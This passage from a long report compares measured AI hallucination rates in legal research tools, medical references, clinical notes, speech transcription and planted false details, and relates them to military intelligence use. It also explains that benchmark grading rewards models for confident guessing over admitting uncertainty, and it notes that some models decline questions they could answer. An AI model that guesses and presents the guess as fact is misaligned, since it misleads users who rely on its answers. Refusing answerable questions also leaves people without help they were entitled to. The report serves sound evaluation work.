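| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

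GPT-4, which the researchers tested without any documents, hallucinated more often than all three. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but far less than advertised.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate per question, but a lawyer would find them very different to use. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers and usually failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time. Magesh and colleagues found that when the tools gave a direct response, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

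Westlaw hallucinates more often than Lexis+ AI partly because its answers are longer, averaging 350 words against 219. On the rough assumption that errors are spread evenly over the words, a 350-word Lexis+ AI answer would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time, and length would explain about half the difference between the tools.

Hallucination rates varied surprisingly little with the kind of question. They were slightly higher for questions about particular jurisdictions and recent changes, but general questions also produced many hallucinations. Accuracy was highest on questions with false premises, which GPT-4 had often accepted in the earlier study. GPT-4 did well on them this time, but it was a newer version, and the premises were easier to doubt (a theft of sunlight, for example, rather than an imaginary dissent in a real case). The scoring was also more lenient, since a refusal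 counted as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. The two studies therefore don't show that the problem of false premises has gone away.

### How retrieval goes wrong

Magesh and colleagues could often trace an error to its cause because the tools displayed the documents they had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source defining moral turpitude, a different idea with a similar name. Westlaw's hallucinations most often involved bad reasoning, which contributed to 61% of them. Its search results often seemed relevant, but the model misread them, and in several cases it stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

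Two kinds of mistake have obvious military counterparts. The first is relying on law that is no longer in force. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching vehicles as valid and cited as support the decision that had overturned it. An intelligence database also contains reports that later reports have corrected, and a search for similar wording will find both. The second is misattributing statements. Westlaw reported that a court had recognised certain property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. The equivalent in intelligence analysis is mistaking a source's claim for a finding.

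Outright fabrication was only a small part of the problem. Magesh and colleagues argue that misgrounding can be more dangerous than an invented case, because the citation leads to a real document and the reader has to study it to find the error. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat a working link as proof of accuracy.

### The vendors and the first version

The first version of the study, released in spring 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics could object that it judged Thomson Reuters by Ask Practical Law AI, which has a narrow library, rather than by the company's main research tool. Magesh and colleagues reply that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and that it marketed Ask Practical Law AI for general legal research.

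Thomson Reuters granted access after the release. The researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool in late May and added the results to the updated 2024 manuscript. The complaint had some substance, since the Westlaw tool, the broader product, gave accurate answers about twice as often as the narrower one, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

LexisNexis answered that it had promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. It also released a second version of its tool, which the study does not cover. Magesh and colleagues consider the promise nearly empty, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet it. Much of this dispute is about the definition of "hallucination" rather than the facts. A buyer who hears "hallucination-free" will probably expect true answers, while the company was promising links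 to real documents.

The study's figures have limits even if one accepts its definition. Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote hard questions and say that their figures don't estimate the rate in everyday legal work, which only the vendors could measure. With 202 questions, sampling error alone makes the 17% uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The tools also changed during the test. The range of "17 to 33%" therefore describes three products on difficult questions in spring 2024 and is not a general rate for legal AI. It does refute the claim the study set out to test, that retrieval had solved the problem.

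UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17 to 33% as the hallucination rate for legal research systems with retrieval, and cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example of the problem. Nobody seems to have repeated the test behind those figures on the versions of Lexis and Westlaw that lawyers were using by 2026.

### Lawyers without AI

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares AI tools with lawyers, a comparison missing from the figures above. Law firms gave Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, about 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions over two weeks and could use any tools except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing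 who or what had written them.

The AI products scored 74 to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78 to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a Business Wire press release from Alexi, one of the companies tested.

Subtracting these scores from 100 doesn't reliably give a hallucination rate, because each answer could earn up to three points for accuracy, and one with minor factual errors still earned two. If a fifth of the answers were completely wrong and the rest perfect, the score would be 80% and subtraction would give the correct hallucination rate of 20%. But if every answer contained a minor factual error, the score would be 67% and the hallucination rate 100%.

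Answers also lost points for omissions, which lowered the lawyers' scores. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% and the AI products 80 to 100%, mainly because the lawyers left out the exceptions. Yet the lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall, which Vals AI attributes to their shorter, more direct answers. A combined score does not distinguish a short answer that omits an exception from a long one that is wrong, although they pose different risks for a commander.

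The lawyers also did better on a question that depended on context, about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. They recognised the language of finance and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they answered as if the question were about real estate. Military writing uses many ordinary words with special meanings, so similar mistakes seem likely there.

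The choice of participants limits what the comparison can show. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors that expect a poor result are the most likely to withdraw, so the published scores are probably better than those of legal AI as a whole. The lawyers also all came from a single firm. Still, the report makes it hard to assume that unaided professionals are the safe alternative.

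### Lawyers with AI

In practice, lawyers edit what the AI tool produces. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, a researcher from a trial of this arrangement argues that the right question is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it.

Schwarcz and colleagues describe that trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. It was the first randomised trial of retrieval tools and reasoning models in legal work. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students from two universities each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client. They did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Each student's tasks were randomly assigned to these three conditions.

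Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises the published results as productivity gains of 38 to 140% on five of the six tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at roughly the same rate as work done without AI. o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations.

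A tool that retrieves sources can make mistakes and still add little error to the finished work, perhaps because its users correct some of them. A model with better reasoning but no legal sources evidently still fabricated material. Both findings come from students using 2024 tools in exercises, without the danger of combat. It is unclear how far they apply to an officer with only a few minutes to spare.

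### Errors that reached the courts

Since *Mata*, courts have caught many more lawyers and litigants citing material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a blog post of 4 June, put the total at 1,545. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, put it at 2,184 by 10 October, with 1,492 in the United States. The total rose by about five a day between the two dates.

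The database does show that hallucinations get past whatever checks precede filing, and that they continued to do so long after the problem became famous. When *Mata* was in the news, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would warn other professionals, but by May 2025 that hope looked naive to him (Willison, 2025).

A hallucination rate can't be calculated from the database because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 639 bad filings in those four months would be 0.6% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.006% of ten million. Wider use of AI and closer checking by judges and opponents both seem more likely explanations for the rise in the count than worsening models.

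The mix of errors in Charlotin's database is also unrepresentative, because it includes only errors that someone caught and a court then wrote about. Invented cases are easy to expose, but when a real case doesn't support the argument, a judge may blame the lawyer's reasoning rather than a machine. The database therefore provides little evidence about this second kind of error, called misgrounding, which was a major problem in the tests of research tools. It would also miss most errors of any kind that nobody checks for.

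### The spread within one profession

A "legal hallucination rate" quoted in arguments about war could be almost any number. On federal cases alone, GPT-4's rate ranged from 0% to 96% depending on the question and the court. Lexis+ AI's rate depends on what counts as an error. It was 17% by the researchers' definition, but would presumably be close to zero if only citations to nonexistent cases counted, and 35% if every failure to give a correct answer with sources counted.

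Retrieval also affects error rates, but two tools that use it differed widely. Among complete answers, Westlaw's were wrong about twice as often as Lexis's. Knowing that a military system uses retrieval is therefore not enough to predict its error rate.

Dahl and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on about 14% of general questions. In their own, similar test, it contradicted itself on 73% of questions about the central holdings of Supreme Court cases and 22% of questions about what happened to the cases afterwards. The subject may explain much of the difference between 14% and 73%, but not the difference between 22% and 73%, since both of those rates are for legal questions.

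Which legal error rate a military user applies should depend on how the model gets its facts. An officer who asks a chatbot about an obscure unit without attaching documents depends on what the model remembers, much as in the memory tests, where GPT-4 was wrong more than half the time. An analyst who uses a model to search a store of reports is closer to a lawyer using Lexis or Westlaw. She should worry less about invented reports than about real ones that are out of date or that the model has misread.

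## Error rates measured in medical references, advice and clinical notes

Medical researchers have tested language models on a wider range of tasks than legal researchers have. They have asked models for references and advice, and have also had them write doctors' notes from conversations, transcribe speech, and assess patients whose files contained a false detail. The hallucination rates they report run from about 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tasks, so a military user who applies a medical rate needs to know which task it came from.

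### Invented references

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write 30 short papers for general readers, with at least three references each. Two researchers searched for all 115 references in Medline, the main index of medical journals, and in two other databases. They found that 47% did not exist, 46% pointed to real articles but got at least one detail wrong, and 7% were correct.

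The first two figures cover very different kinds of error, so it would be misleading to add them and say that ChatGPT got 93% of its references wrong. The most common mistake was in the article's PubMed number, a serial number that few readers need if they have the title. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that accuracy might have been better if they had not asked for it. They also cite earlier studies that found errors in 4 to 48% of citations in medical journals. ChatGPT's 46% rate of faulty details is bad but within that range, though published authors presumably seldom cite articles that do not exist.

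The share of references that ChatGPT invented also varied by specialty, from 10% in immunology to 75% in lung medicine, but these differences are rough because each specialty had only 9 to 14 references. In the larger samples for the three kinds of topic, ChatGPT invented 66% of its references on healthcare disparities, compared with about 35% on prevention and on recent advances.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) set three models the harder task of finding studies for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria. They gave the models the criteria from 11 reviews of trials on shoulder tendon problems and asked for the trials. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. This rule covers a real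 article cited with the wrong first author and year, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues would have called inaccurate. The hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 (of 139 references), 29% for GPT-4 (of 119) and 91% for Google's Bard (of 104).

The references that passed this check were still often useless. The prompt asked for randomised trials, but only about half of GPT-4's 85 real references were to such trials. GPT-4 found 15 of the 109 trials that the human reviewers had used. An officer who asked a model without a search tool for every report of a certain kind would probably also get irrelevant reports and miss relevant ones, and a hallucination rate doesn't measure either problem.

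Other studies of early ChatGPT versions found very different rates of invented references on similar tasks. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, list five medical studies, including the one by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in which 17 to 69% of references were invented. *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research* (2023) reports that 15% of 86 references were invented, and *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023) reports 31% of 610. Walters and Wilder also tested 636 citations themselves and, according to *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024), found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% and GPT-4 18%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in both studies that compared them, but its rate was much higher in one study than in the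 other, so the ranking of models seems to carry over between tests better than the rates do.

Chatbots were still inventing references in 2026. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical product, returned some invented citations. The test also shows why people keep using general chatbots for literature searches, since Claude found 21 real and relevant articles that no other tool found.

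### Real sources that do not support the statement

All these studies measure whether a cited article exists or whether its details are right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not check the text of the 30 papers, so even the 7% of references that were correct may not have supported the sentences that cited them.

SourceCheckup, a test that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checks for this second problem, misgrounding, by comparing each medical statement in a model's answer with the source cited for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) summarises their finding that a valid link did not guarantee that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the model used retrieval. Legal researchers found the same problem with Lexis and Westlaw. Because the legal and medical literatures are so different, this agreement makes it more likely that a military system that cites its reports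 would also have the problem.

The paper also requires that the source be adequate for the reader's purpose. A real study may support a statement about adults but not help in treating a child, and a checker who only compares statements with sources would not notice this problem.

### Questions and recommendations

Researchers who test models on medical questions usually count the answers that contain at least one hallucination. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2024) tested models on a Belgian medical licensing exam and found hallucinations in 7% of answers from GPT-4 and Bing, 15% from ChatGPT and 22% from Bard. On a question about the risk that a 40-year-old woman will have a child with Down syndrome, ChatGPT correctly wrote that the risk was about 1 in 100, but then converted this to 10% and chose the wrong answer. A document giving the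 correct figure would not necessarily have prevented this error, since ChatGPT had already stated the risk correctly.

Chatbots released since then have not clearly done better on patients' questions, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (2026) covers 432 answers about heart failure, 108 from each chatbot. Two reviewers checked the answers against an American clinical guideline and other evidence, and they agreed closely on which contained hallucinations. The rate was 6% for DeepSeek, 7% for ChatGPT, 9% for Copilot and 15% for Perplexity. These rates are quite uncertain with so few answers (9 to 23% for Perplexity), but chance would not easily explain the difference among the four. Perplexity is built around web search, so its high rate is another sign that retrieval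 alone does not make a product reliable.

Recommending treatment for a particular patient seems to be harder. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested models on decisions about acute stroke, which require combining the details of a case to choose a treatment. A single model had a mean hallucination rate of 34% and a mean omission rate of 39%. Splitting the work among several cooperating models lowered these to 21% and 25%. The gap between 34% for stroke and 6 to 15% for heart failure is only suggestive, because different people judged the two sets of answers by different rules. But the stroke task is a much closer parallel to recommending targets than explaining heart failure to patients is.

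Many medical studies do not measure hallucination. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had counted hallucinations. One of the two found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from carers. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level (roughly three divided by the sample size).

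### Notes written from a consultation

A model writing a note from a conversation has all the material it needs, much like a staff officer summarising a meeting or a set of reports. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly to compare different instructions. Two doctors checked every sentence of a note against the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant points the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

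Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations. The doctors classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Nearly a third of the hallucinations were negations, where the note denied something relevant that the transcript contained. A summary of an intercepted call would contain the same kind of error if it turned "we have left the building" into "we have not left the building".

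The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. Omissions were so much more common than hallucinations that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, even though, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was.

The average note had 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share was probably lower, because the errors clustered. In one experiment, GPT-4 split the conversation into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. This method produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments, and 25 of the 54 were major. A structured prompt without the extra step produced 4 major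 hallucinations, and a revised version of that prompt produced 1. Intelligence software that extracts facts from reports before writing an assessment may work in a similar way, so its developers should not assume that the extra step reduces errors.

The 1.47% is therefore an average over set-ups that performed very differently, including some that Asgari and colleagues rejected, and it is not the error rate of any system a doctor could buy. In one experiment the model revised a note that already contained errors. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison, since those notes made up one of the 18 experiments.

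The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. An earlier study cited by Asgari and colleagues found about one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. The 450 model-written notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. The comparison is loose because different people judged the two sets of notes, but it suggests that human-written notes also contain unsupported statements.

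Results may well be worse in practice. Asgari and all her co-authors worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product used some of the prompts they tested. They refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations they used for scoring, so the best results may partly reflect a good fit to those conversations. Real patients may also be harder to follow than people acting out a consultation.

Other studies of summarising have found much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a proposed checklist for such research, cites published rates from 1.47 to 61.6%, the lowest being the figure from Asgari and colleagues. It also cites a review of 30 studies in which only two tested their model on data from an outside institution. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025), models summarised reports on the removal of blood clots from brain arteries and hallucinated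 at rates of 23 to 25%. In three-quarters of those errors, the model gave the wrong side of the body or the wrong reopened vessel. Military reports contain many details of this kind, such as which bank of a river a unit is on, where a wrong word looks as natural as the right one.

Comparisons with human writers also give mixed results. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared notes used to hand emergency patients over to another team. Physician-written notes got the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings, and model-written notes in 65%. However, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites an earlier study in which evaluators rated 45% of model summaries as equal to those of medical experts and 36% as better. One plausible reason for the difference is that writing a handoff note requires judgment about what the next doctor will need, while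 summarising a radiology report starts from text that is already short and organised.

### Transcribed speech

Many clinical notes begin as recordings, so errors can enter before any text reaches a language model. OpenAI's Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, can produce whole sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers then reviewed by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed from each other and were longer than what the speaker had said.

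They found hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" and killing a number of people. The researchers considered something in 38% of the transcripts with hallucinations harmful, such as violence, an invented name or a false medical condition. The method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times, so 1.4% is probably too low.

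The recordings averaged only 10 seconds. Some produced a hallucination in only one run, so the rate in a single run was about 1.2% of transcripts. If the errors were independent, a ten-minute conversation cut into 60 such pieces would have about an even chance of containing at least one hallucination. That estimate is more useful than the 1.2% figure to an analyst reading a transcript of an intercepted call.

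Silence seems to be part of the cause. Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% of those from the control group. Hallucinations were more likely in recordings with longer stretches without speech, even after Koenecke and colleagues allowed for age, education and other differences. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version of Whisper hallucinated text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech at all. Intercepted radio traffic often has long gaps and static between short messages, so the 1.4% is a doubtful guide to how often Whisper would hallucinate on it.

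Hallucination rates also differ between products. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations when they ran the 187 problem recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. The test favored those services, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of longer recordings from the same archive, transcribed in October 2023, and again found hallucinations only in Whisper, at a rate of at least 0.9%.

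OpenAI has improved Whisper since the first test. In December 2023 it hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 problem recordings, and a check of 250 random recordings found one new case. But few doctors would check a transcript against the recording, and Mei and colleagues cite reporting that one medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million visits.

### A false detail in the file

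Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put false details in the input and recorded what models did with them, whereas the errors in the studies described so far came from the model. According to Respan, a software vendor that describes the design, the researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and gave them to six models.

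Omar and colleagues counted a hallucination whenever the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. The rate ranged from 50 to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding a prompt meant to reduce hallucinations, which Respan describes as a single line, lowered the average rate from 66 to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53 to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, made no significant difference.

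A warning in the prompt could also make a model treat true but unusual details as false, much as Llama 2 answered that real court cases did not exist. This error cannot appear in a test where every case contains a false detail, so a test of the same prompt on military files should include some files without false details.

An intelligence file can easily contain a false report. An informant may lie for money, an enemy may plant a document, or an honest observer may mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. Suppose that one of 20 reports on a town describes a weapons store that does not exist. A model asked for an assessment might repeat the claim and add an explanation of what the weapons are for and which group probably controls them. The analysis would then seem to support the report, although it is based entirely on that report. The danger is similar with legal questions about imaginary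 dissents, which GPT-4 usually answered as if the dissents were real.

The parallel with military use is imperfect. A model with enough medical knowledge could notice that a disease does not exist, but the text may contain no sign that a report of a plausible weapons store is false. A model would therefore probably accept the false report more often, and a general warning would probably help less. However, a real file may hold reports that contradict the false one, and a model could be told to look for these conflicts. A good summary may also need to mention the weapons store, but it should attribute the claim to the single informant who reported it and add no details. A military version of the test would have to score repeating a claim with its source separately from adding details to it.

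HIT Consultant (2026), a health technology news site, reports on a later study of false claims in realistic hospital documents. Eyal Klang, who also worked on the 2025 experiment, said that a claim's wording influences these models more than its accuracy does. If he is right, models would be more likely to accept a false report in the standard format of an official message than the same claim in a social media post. The site also warns that a model summarising patient records could amplify an error introduced by another AI system. Intelligence staff who file model-written summaries alongside the original reports would run the same risk.

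Newer models may not be safer in this respect. Respan, a vendor, reports that in a 2026 follow-up with the same design, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Respan's summary is weaker evidence than the study itself, but still a reason to test a new model on false inputs before assuming that it handles them better.

### The rates side by side

The table gives the main rates with the unit for each. The denominators range from a ten-second recording to an entire patient case.

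| Task | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| References for short medical papers | ChatGPT-3.5 | References that do not exist | 47% |
| References for systematic reviews | GPT-3.5 | References with two of three key details wrong | 40% |
| The same | GPT-4 | The same | 29% |
| The same | Bard | The same | 91% |
| Medical exam questions | Six chatbots | Answers with a hallucination | 7–22% |
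| Heart failure questions (2026) | Four chatbots | Answers with a hallucination | 6–15% |
| Stroke treatment (2026) | Single models | Hallucination in recommendations, mean | 34% |
| Stroke treatment (2026) | Several models together | The same | 21% |
| Notes from consultations | GPT-4 | Sentences of the note that are hallucinations | 1.47% |
| The same | GPT-4 | Sentences of the transcript wrongly left out | 3.45% |
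| Transcribed speech | Whisper | Recordings of about 10 seconds with a hallucination | 1.4% |
| Recordings without speech | Whisper, later version | Recordings for which it wrote any text | 40.3% |
| Cases with a planted false detail | Six models | Cases in which the model elaborated on it | 50–82% |
| The same, with a warning | Six models | The same, mean | 44% |

Most of the more than 30-fold gap in the last column between writing notes (1.47%) and handling a case with a false detail (50% at best) comes from measuring the first per sentence and the second per case, so it does not show that models are that much more reliable at writing notes. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have affected as many as 42% of the 450 notes, and the estimate that assumes independent errors was 35%.

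Even if the two rates used the same unit, they would measure different things. Every case that Omar and colleagues used contained a false detail, so their rate measures how often a model elaborates on a false detail when one is present. The frequency of this error in ordinary work also depends on how many files contain a false detail. If a model elaborates on half of the false details it is given and one file in 50 contains one, the error will affect 1% of files. If an enemy has planted a false detail in half of the files, it will affect 25%.

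The two tests also reward opposite behaviour. Asgari and colleagues scored each note against the transcript, so a sentence that faithfully recorded a patient's mistaken belief was correct. A model that treated all its input as true could have a hallucination rate near zero in their test and still build on every false detail in the other test. An intelligence system has to report its sources accurately and also identify claims in them that may be false, and a low error rate on clinical notes is evidence only of the first ability.

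## Whether newer models and supplied documents have made the early rates obsolete

Most of the legal and medical rates come from models released in 2023 or 2024. Few people would likely deploy those models today, and many current products look facts up instead of relying on memory. Newer models seem to hallucinate less, and supplying documents helps further. But recent tests still find high rates on hard questions, and retrieval is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing errors in how models use real ones.

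### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination as an ordinary statistical error. It starts with the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. Such a model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as how to spell a plural. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday can only guess or abstain. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

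Their theorem sets a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. The minimum is roughly the singleton rate, the share of training statements about something the text mentions only once. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many things appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many others.

Suppose the training text contains a million statements that name the commander of a military unit. Of these, 800,000 repeat the same facts about well-known units, and each of the other 200,000 is the only mention of its unit, so the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's estimate, the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being about a unit that the training text doesn't mention. A base model asked about units in the same proportions would get at least about 20% of the answers wrong.

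The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training statements and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. If *δ* is zero and every question has 1,000 possible wrong names, the guaranteed minimum in the example is only about 8%, because the term for sample size takes off 12 percentage points. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, it would be about 18%.

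The minimum is also an average over questions whose topics appear in the same proportions as in the training text. An analyst who asked only about obscure units would get a far higher error rate than 20%. GPT-4 similarly did worse on the central holdings of little-cited Supreme Court cases than on those of famous cases.

An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out both prompts and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements it omits. A further assumption about the probabilities of facts removes this problem. The theory explains well why scarce facts cause errors, but nobody could use it to calculate a rate for a military system without knowing what was in the training text.

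### Where the minimum does not apply

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the theorem Cossio sets out, because the theorem requires one correct output for every input, so abstaining counts as a failure.

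The products that people use have had further training, which can make *δ* large. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before that training and less well afterwards. If *δ* is large enough, the theorem gives no minimum. It also gives none for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge is open, because *m* is then 1 and the correction exceeds 100%. Kalai and colleagues use other theorems for questions with few possible answers.

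The minimum also does not apply when the answer is in a document supplied by the user. If the report names the unit's commander, the model can copy the name without having seen it in training. But it may still misread or miscount. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better models can reduce such errors even without more documents.

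### Why further training leaves some guessing

Models may be able to learn to abstain, but current ones still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions on which each guess has a 10% chance of being right. It can expect 10 points if it guesses every time and none if it abstains. A developer who wants the highest score will therefore end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. A model that guessed every time would then expect to score −800, while one that abstained would still score zero.

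A model that can search for documents still has an incentive to guess, because guessing scores higher than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models hallucinate because grading rewards guessing is plausible, but they support it only with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks. A stronger test would train the same model under one grading scheme that rewards guessing and one that doesn't, then compare the results.

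### How abstention changes the rates

HalluLens, the benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, records abstentions as well as errors. Its test of short factual questions uses 5,000 Wikipedia pages, which a program selects from ten bands of difficulty based on how central each page is in a network of links. One language model writes a question from each page, and another marks the answers. Bang and colleagues found that the marking model judged correctness accurately about 96% of the time.

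They tested 13 models, all from 2024. The table gives results for four of them. The share of wrong answers per question is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong, per question asked | Wrong, per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 19% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 85% |

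The range of 27 to 85% in the Pentagon debate comes from the last column. Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to "frontier models", the most advanced ones, but the 85% belongs to Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. Their figure of 94% for questions about nonexistent things also comes from a small model, Mistral 7B, which was asked about invented names of species and medicines. GPT-4o accepted 66% of those names as real, but only 19% of invented businesses, events and products. Llama 3.1 405B scored 27% partly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions, although Wikipedia contained all the answers.

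A newer version of a model can decline fewer questions than the one before it. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the questions, while Llama 3.3 70B declined 20%. The newer version gave more right answers (40%, up from 30%), but its wrong answers rose from 18% to 40% of all questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It might be an improvement for a staff officer drafting a background note, but it almost certainly isn't for an analyst proposing a target.

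*AA-Omniscience* (2025), another benchmark, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. According to the Substack writer karozieminski, the rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model that got 57 of 100 questions right, got 37 wrong and declined 6 would have a rate of 86%, because it gave wrong answers to 37 of the 43 questions it didn't get right. It would be wrong on 37% of all questions and 39% of those it answered. The 86% mainly shows that GPT-5.5 rarely abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

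### Recent models on legal and medical questions

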